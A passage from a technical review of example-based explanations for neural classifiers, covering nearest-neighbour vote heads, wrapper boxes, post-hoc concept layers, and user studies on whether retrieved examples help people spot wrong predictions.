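Accuracy hardly changed when the vote replaced the last layer. It went from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. Credibility was also a more conservative measure of confidence than the usual softmax probability. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the original network's average probability for its chosen digit was 33%.

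In one demonstration they used neighbours post hoc instead. A standard image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved the ten nearest training images from the predicted class, and most of these also showed a ball in the air, which suggested that the ball had influenced the prediction. To test this, they cropped out the football, and the prediction changed to "racket". The use was post hoc because the network's own head made both predictions, and the search could return only images from the class the head had already chosen.

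Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to text. Accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.1 percentage points across two kinds of network and five tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They describe storing the network's own prediction with each training text, whereas Papernot and McDaniel store the label from the data. Storing predictions keeps wrong labels from entering the vote directly, but it lets in any mistakes the original last layer makes on the training texts.

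They also used the vote to find important words, by removing each word and measuring how many neighbours stopped agreeing. In sentences of about 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words on average, compared with 5.8 when they measured the drop in softmax probability. The shorter list is easier to read, but it describes the classifier that votes rather than the original softmax classifier.

Voting in every layer produces a long explanation. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, use a single layer and ten neighbours. Each neighbour has a weight of one tenth, so the user can add up the votes by hand. They tested all 20 convolutional layers of the image network ResNet18 and found that the choice of layer affected accuracy far more than the number of neighbours did. The middle layers worked best for digits and pictures of clothing.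 For photographs of animals and vehicles, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the original network, but layer 15 did much worse.

A developer who takes the embedding from a middle layer discards the later layers as well as the head. This may produce a good classifier, but it weakens the suggestion by Dong and colleagues that the neighbours offer insight into how ResNet18 classifies. Neighbours from layer 14 reflect what the network has computed by that point, but not what the remaining layers and the head do with it.

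### The wrapper-box experiments

*Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison of old and new heads. A wrapper box is a simple classifier fitted to the embeddings of a trained neural model. The paper tests three kinds: a vote among the five nearest training texts, a shallow decision tree, and a method that groups the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster centre.

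The experiments used two datasets. ToxiGen contains 9,900 statements that people rated for toxicity. E-SNLI contains about 569,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the accuracy of three language models with their original last layers, and the change in percentage points when a vote among the five nearest neighbours replaced that layer.

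| Language model | ToxiGen, original head | Change | E-SNLI, original head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.85% | +0.74 | 90.28% | +0.11 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.77% | +0.96 | 91.75% | −0.77 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.38% | 0.00 | 90.85% | −0.62 |

Su and colleagues also compared precision, recall and a score that combines the two. Across all wrapper boxes, they report statistically significant differences in 6 of 48 comparisons on ToxiGen and 13 of 48 on E-SNLI, and conclude that performance is largely comparable. A total of 48 would require four kinds of wrapper box, but the results cover three, which makes 36 comparisons per collection. All 13 differences on E-SNLI are among those 36, so the correct proportion is 36% rather than 27%.

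The lack of significant differences on ToxiGen is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with only 940 test statements, the significance test could detect only accuracy differences larger than about 3.5 points.

The kinds of mistakes a classifier makes can change even when its accuracy stays similar. With DeBERTa-large on ToxiGen, the vote raised precision, the share of flagged statements that were toxic, from 70.5% to 75.5%. It lowered recall, the share of toxic statements that were flagged, from 73.9% to 68.3%. A moderator might accept that trade-off, but a clinic would probably not accept losing five points of recall on melanomas, even if overall accuracy rose slightly.

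Su and colleagues describe the examples behind all three wrapper boxes as faithful, but by the deletion test, only the neighbour vote gives an intrinsic explanation by example. The clustering method stores only its centres, so, like the decision tree, it doesn't need the training texts after fitting. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the developer keeps the texts for these two methods only to display them.

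### Deleting cases until the answer changes

Because the prediction is a vote among the nearest neighbours, anyone can work out which cases would have to be removed to change it. In the toy example, removing lesion A is enough, because the malignant lesion D then replaces it among the neighbours. Someone contesting a decision could question whether those cases belonged in the archive.

Su and colleagues tested this for each wrapper box on the DeBERTa-large embeddings. For the neighbour vote, they deleted training texts with the predicted label one at a time, nearest first, until the majority changed. For comparison, they took a method by Yang and colleagues that uses influence functions to choose which texts to remove from the training data of a linear classifier on the same embeddings. They then refitted that classifier without those texts to check the result.

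| Classifier | ToxiGen: predictions changed | Median texts removed | E-SNLI: predictions changed | Median texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Linear classifier, influence estimate | 27% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |

The medians cover only the predictions that changed. The neighbour vote's perfect score follows from the procedure, since the vote must change by the time every text with the predicted label has been deleted. The number of deletions is more informative. On ToxiGen the median was 211 of 6,980 training texts, although only five texts vote at a time. When one neighbour is deleted, the next nearest replaces it and often has the same label, so a text can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it.

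The influence-based method looks worse in this comparison than it did when Su and colleagues reproduced its original experiments, where it changed 89.5% of predictions about the sentiment of tweets. They point out that it was designed for two classes, whereas E-SNLI has three, and they suspect that the shortage of toxic statements in ToxiGen hurt it too. The comparison also involves different classifiers, so it does not isolate the quality of the search.

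A more serious limitation, which applies to all the rows, is that Su and colleagues kept the encoder fixed after it had learnt from every training text, including the ones they later removed. The result for a ToxiGen statement therefore means that deleting those 211 texts from the archive would change the vote. It doesn't establish that a system trained without them from the beginning would give a different answer, because the new encoder might place every text somewhere else. Rajani and colleagues retrained the whole network in their removal test, but they measured overall performance, not whether particular answers changed.

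### Cases used and cases shown

An intrinsic explanation is complete only if it shows the user every training case used in the prediction. Su and colleagues write $n$ for the number of cases used and $m$ for the number shown. If $n$ is large and $m = n$, the explanation is faithful but may overwhelm the user. Showing only some of the cases ($m < n$) shortens the explanation but makes it less faithful. If $n$ is small and $m = n$, the explanation is both short and faithful, but the classifier may be less accurate.

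The size of $n$ varies widely among the methods.

| Method | Cases or votes behind one prediction |
|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, neighbour vote | 5 |
| Dong and colleagues | 10 |
| Wallace and colleagues, network with five stored layers | 375 |
| Su and colleagues, clusters on ToxiGen | 1,800 or 5,180 |

A small $n$ may not reduce accuracy much when the vote is in a single layer. In early experiments, Su and colleagues found similar results with one, three, five, seven and nine neighbours, and Dong and colleagues also found that the number made little difference. A developer with data like theirs can use five neighbours and show them all. This is practical for photographs, which fit on one screen, but five long documents may be too much to read.

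If there is room for only some of the cases, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest ones whose majority label matches the prediction. Like filtering by predicted class, this can remove a useful warning. One ToxiGen statement said that government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. Human raters had labelled it harmful, but the vote wrongly classified it as benign. The nearest training text expressed much the same view and was labelled harmful. If the screen had room for only one case, the user might notice the error if shown that text, but the suggested rule would show a more distant, benign text instead.

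Printing the full vote count beside the selected cases would solve most of this problem. "Three of five benign" takes up little space, determines the answer, and shows that two neighbours were not labelled benign.

### Which classifier the examples explain

These explanations are easy to defend when the new classifier makes the decisions, but harder to defend when a company keeps using the old head and offers the neighbours' vote to explain that head's answers. Su and colleagues rule this out, stating that their examples explain the wrapper box and "*not* the original neural model". Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* that converting a model with their method, KMEx, produces "another model". KMEx replaces the head with a comparison to a few average embeddings per class.

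The two classifiers can give the same label for different reasons. Suppose a new malignant lesion has the embedding (2.7, 1.0). Its nearest cases are C, D and A, so the vote is "malignant" by two to one, and the old head also outputs "malignant". Deleting C and D from the archive leaves three benign lesions, so the vote changes to "benign". The old head still outputs "malignant" because it does not use the archive to classify.

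The original and replacement classifiers can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. On ToxiGen, DeBERTa-large was wrong on 17.2% of the statements with its original head and on 16.3% with the neighbour vote. If the two classifiers made no mistakes in common, they would disagree on about a third of the statements. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely reproduced a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, yet underperformed on the actual costs. A developer therefore has to measure both agreement with the old classifier and accuracy on the true labels.

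On seven image collections, KMEx's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original network's. Gautam and colleagues also compared maps of the pixels that most affected each classifier's output, using a measure that is zero when two maps are identical. KMEx's maps differed from the original's by 0.09 to 0.72, while those of ProtoPNet, which developers train from the start, differed by 0.75 to 4.79. KMEx's similarity to the original is expected because it keeps the original encoder, where most of the computation takes place, so the similarity is weak evidence about the last step, where the two classifiers differ.

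Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, point out that a linear head already compares the embedding with one list of weights per class, so each list could count as a prototype for its class. However, these lists do not resemble the training data. Their average cosine similarity to embeddings of their own class was about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for class averages. Replacing the head with averages of groups within each class lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. The developer therefore has to choose between prototypes that faithfully describe the original head but are not recognisable as examples, and recognisable examples that describe a new classifier.

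A company that keeps the old head can state that a second classifier, built on the same embeddings, reaches the same answer from these cases, and can report the share of its patients for whom the two classifiers agree. When they disagree, as they do for the query at (2.0, 1.0), the company should either withhold the statement or report the disagreement as a sign that the case is borderline.

Some systems combine both classifiers. Rajani and colleagues keep the network's answer when its highest probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise, they use the neighbours' answer. The neighbours explain the confident answers post hoc and the uncertain ones intrinsically, so the display has to state which classifier produced the answer.

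### Concept layers added after training

Developers can also replace the head with a layer of named concepts. They keep the encoder, train a layer that turns the embedding into scores for concepts such as "striped" or "yellow belly", and train a new head that takes only those scores as input. The new classifier computes its predictions from these scores, so the explanation they provide is intrinsic to it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., June 2026) showed that such a classifier can be accurate even when its concept scores do not measure the concepts they are named after.

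They first replaced the concepts with random combinations of the numbers in the embedding. With enough of these, accuracy approached that of the original network, and real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones. The toy embedding shows why. Suppose one "concept" is the sum of the two numbers and another is their difference. For the query at (2.0, 1.0), the scores are 3.0 and 1.0. A new head can average them to recover the first number, 2.0, and then apply the old threshold of 1.9. It therefore always makes the same predictions as the old head, whatever the developer names the two scores.

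Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the correct concepts. They compared the trained head with a fixed rule that treats the concept scores as correct and derives the class from them.

| How the concept layer was trained | Accuracy with trained head | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% |
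| Correct labels, very different images | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from an automatic object detector | 100% | 4% |

With 36 classes, guessing would give about 3% accuracy. Random labelling errors did little harm because they tended to cancel out. The detector's errors were systematic, and the trained head learnt to compensate for them, so the problem didn't show in the head's accuracy.

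A majority vote has no trained weights that could compensate in this way. If the nearest cases usually had unrelated diagnoses, the vote would be inaccurate, so its accuracy is evidence that nearby cases tend to share a diagnosis. They may still lie close together because their photographs contain a ruler, since the new classifier reuses the old encoder and everything it learnt.

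## Whether seeing examples helps people judge a prediction

Studies often fail to separate three ways an explanation by example can succeed. People may like the explanation, trust the model more, or get better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Only the last shows that people learned something from the examples.

Examples can raise a person's overall accuracy while making them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 lesions, and a doctor accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The clinic then adds similar cases to the screen, and the doctor accepts 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. The doctor's correct judgements, which include rejecting wrong answers, rise from 70 to 77, but the doctor now accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate of 95%.

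### What people like and trust

In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) say they choose examples to persuade the user that an answer is correct, rather than to explain how the system found it. They asked 30 staff and students to choose the more convincing of two cases for predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal limit. When one case came from a method that looks for cases close to the decision boundary and the other from an older method based on scoring rules written by experts, 27 people preferred the first and two preferred the second. Every prediction was correct, so the experiment could not show whether such cases would make a wrong prediction equally convincing.

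Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, used the same kind of task but made about half the predictions wrong, without telling the participants. For each of 12 predictions, 89 people rated how informative and convincing the explanation was and whether they would trust the system in future. The similarity of the retrieved case affected the ratings for convincingness and trust, and the correctness of the prediction affected all three ratings, but Gates and colleagues do not claim to have established the direction of either effect. When they controlled for similarity and correctness, adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome lowered all three ratings.

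Trust can also change without any improvement in judgement. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a 2026 experiment with about 6,400 trials. People followed a model's predictions more often when they read a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy did not change significantly. A language model wrote these explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence about retrieved examples.

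### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on 950 people. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The study hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

Two of the four models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree is a decision tree that branches at each step according to whether a prototype appears in the photograph. The other two explanations are heatmaps, which colour the important parts of the image. GradCAM produces them post hoc for an ordinary network, whereas BagNet computes its prediction by adding up the evidence in its heatmap.

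Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, also used bird images. They showed 33 people the five nearest training images of the predicted species, and showed another 27 the nearest image from each of the classifier's five top-ranked species.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
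| | BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| | ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| | ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Five images of the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 |
| | One image from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 |

The last column matters most, because someone who accepts everything would score zero there. Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between the two studies, which used different screens and classifiers. In every row, people accepted at least half of the wrong answers.

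Showing several species more than doubled the difference between how often people rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones, although they also rejected more right answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier errs. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the classifier identified 88.6% of the test birds correctly. If people behaved the same way with 1,000 birds classified at that accuracy, those who saw only the predicted species would catch 25 of the 114 errors and reject 80 right answers. Those who saw five species would catch 56 errors and reject 179 right answers.

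Catching 31 more errors would therefore mean about 99 more false alarms. A birdwatcher would be better off accepting every answer, but a clinic might welcome the trade if each false alarm led to a second look at a mole and each extra error caught was a missed melanoma. The experiment had no group without examples, so it does not establish that either display is better than none.

The counterexamples that lowered ratings in the drinking experiment resemble the examples of rival species that helped people catch errors here. The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but a developer who chose between displays by their ratings could easily discard the more informative one.

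In Kim and colleagues' second task, people saw four predictions with their explanations and chose which was right, which reduced the temptation to agree with a prediction just because it was shown. When the model's prediction was correct, people picked it 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Guessing would give 25%. GradCAM did best despite its poor result in the first task, but when the model's prediction was wrong, people using GradCAM found the right species only 26.4% of the time.

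Participants still wanted explanations despite the poor results. On average, they required a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points in a high-risk one.

### How resemblance confirms a wrong answer

In one example from the bird experiment, a classifier wrongly labels a photograph "Caspian tern", and the screen shows five photographs of actual Caspian terns. A person comparing them may notice a black cap and a bright bill in every picture and accept the label. But several other terns have those features, and the classifier may have responded to something else, such as the background. The person has then accepted the label for a reason they came up with themselves, which may have played no part in the prediction.

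The search returned only images of the predicted species, so it would have found Caspian terns whatever the bird was. Their resemblance to the bird is informative only if a bird of another species would have resembled them less. A bird from a similar-looking species would have resembled them almost as much.

This helps explain the mixed results in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), which tested 320 people. Participants judged whether a network's labels were right, and all saw its confidence score. One group also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, which is the most common kind of post hoc retrieval.

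| Images | Confidence score only | With three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals | 72.4% | 76.1% |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the gain over two kinds of heatmap was statistically significant, but the researchers do not report a significant gain over the confidence score alone. The loss on dog breeds was significant. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see the error. When it confused two dog breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most participants did not know the breeds well enough to spot a difference. A dermatologist might notice differences between lesions that these participants would miss, but none of these experiments tested that.

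The network had misclassified two thirds of the images in this experiment, half of those because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. When the researchers considered only unaltered dog photographs and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, people shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, slightly better than the 81.1% from automatically accepting every label above a confidence threshold. This reversal would be expected if neighbours make people more willing to agree with the network, since agreeing is usually correct when most of the network's answers are right.

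Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, tested whether highlighting the parts that match prevents people from inventing their own reasons. In the study, 163 people rated 24 wrong labels and eight right ones from 1 ("disagree strongly" that the label is correct) to 5. Each label came with a retrieved training image, and for half of the wrong labels a box marked an important region in both that image and the one being labelled.

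The boxes made some wrong labels seem more correct. In one of the two image sets, the average rating for ambiguous errors was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. In one such error, the network labelled a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". Kenny and colleagues argue that people reasonably became more lenient once they saw that the network had responded to the lemons. That is plausible for the pie, but the effect is small, and the researchers found it by regrouping the images after seeing the ratings. In a clinic, a better understanding of why the classifier made a mistake would be a poor reason to accept the mistake.

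They say an earlier study, by Kenny, Ford and others in 2021, also showed that examples change how correct people think a wrong label is. Gates and colleagues report that the main effect in that study, which had 184 participants, was on how people understood the system's errors. Neither summary includes a finding that people became better at catching those errors.

### Whether it matters that the model used the examples

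None of these experiments isolates the difference between post hoc and intrinsic examples. Kim and colleagues compared one post hoc method with three intrinsic ones, but the models and the form of the explanation varied too. In the first task, intrinsic methods produced both the largest difference (19.6 points, for ProtoPNet) and the smallest (3.2 points, for ProtoTree).

Participants also saw simplified versions of the prototype explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the screens hid the activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these models do not reach decisions that way. A complete ProtoPNet explanation might work better, but it would be far longer.

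In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested three image classifiers with about 700 participants. One classifier takes a vote among 20 neighbours, and the other two first re-rank the neighbours by comparing small patches of the images. The screen showed up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the predicted class and, for the re-ranking classifiers, also marked the patches they had compared. People who saw the marked patches rejected wrong answers more accurately than those with any other display.

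The comparison did not include post hoc neighbours, so the improvement may have come from the marks rather than from the classifier's use of the patches. People also tended to agree with the classifier when shown intrinsic examples. According to the later bird study, participants in this experiment accepted 81.5% of wrong answers.

Su and colleagues point out that the examples were not faithful in several earlier studies where people preferred other kinds of explanation. They don't cite an experiment in which faithfulness alone made the difference, and they accept that only user studies can show whether explanations improve people's performance.

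When a doctor has to judge whether an answer is right, the pictures probably help about as much if the answer comes from the head as if it comes from a vote among the neighbours. When the head and the vote agree, the doctor sees the same screen either way, so the pictures can't help more in one case than in the other unless someone tells the doctor which classifier is in use.

A difference should appear when people have to predict what the model will do. Correcting a neighbour's diagnosis can change the vote but not the head's answer, so someone who believes the neighbours determine the answer could predict the vote correctly but be wrong about the head. An experiment could show two groups the same pictures, assign each group a different classifier, and ask whether such corrections would change the classifier's answer.

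Cheaper substitutes for such experiments are appearing. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts language models to act as study participants who see a prediction and its two nearest neighbours, each with its true label and the classifier's predicted label. The models' answers are evidence about people only to the extent that they match how people respond on the same task.

### Faithful but confusing, or persuasive but unfaithful

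Some people in the debate over faithfulness argue that an explanation nobody can use is worth little, however accurate it is. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The study asked people with no medical training to tell butterflies from moths, and X-rays of pneumonia from normal ones. To help them decide, they saw one labelled training image from each class, but not the classifier's prediction.

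| How the researchers chose the two images | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest in the classifier's embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in an embedding also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

Although the classifiers were more than 97% accurate, people did 17 points worse with neighbours from the butterfly classifier's embedding than with random images. Images that were close together in the network's embedding often did not look similar to people.

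To correct this, Liu and colleagues collected judgements about which of two images looked more like a third, and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\max\big(d(r, a) - d(r, b) + 1,\; 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings, $r$ is the reference image, and people judged $a$ to be more like it than $b$. If $a$ lies at a distance of 2.0 and $b$ at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5, and it disappears once $b$ is at least 1 further away than $a$. The same embedding then serves for both classification and retrieval, so the neighbours still reflect something the model computes.

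A developer could instead leave the classifier unchanged and use a second model, trained only on human judgements, to find images that look similar. Liu and colleagues call this "persuasion rather than justification", because the examples would come from a model that had no part in the prediction. Critics worry that a convincing but unfaithful display leads people to accept errors. Su and colleagues add that people who wrongly believe an explanation is faithful may come to trust a faulty model.

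Accuracy alone doesn't show whether examples help people judge a prediction. Liu and colleagues also tried a deliberately slanted display that paired the nearest image from the predicted class with the furthest image from the other class. With the improved embedding, accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays. The display pushes people towards the classifier's answer, which works well when the classifier is nearly always right but pushes them towards the error in the remaining cases. Liu and colleagues used it only to test the embedding and advise against it in practice.

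The persuasive display is probably more dangerous in a clinic than the baffling one, because doctors can ignore neighbours that confuse them but have no reason to ignore neighbours they find convincing. Before installing a system, a hospital can measure this danger by giving its own doctors a mixture of cases that the classifier got right and wrong, and comparing how many correct and incorrect predictions they accept with and without the neighbours.
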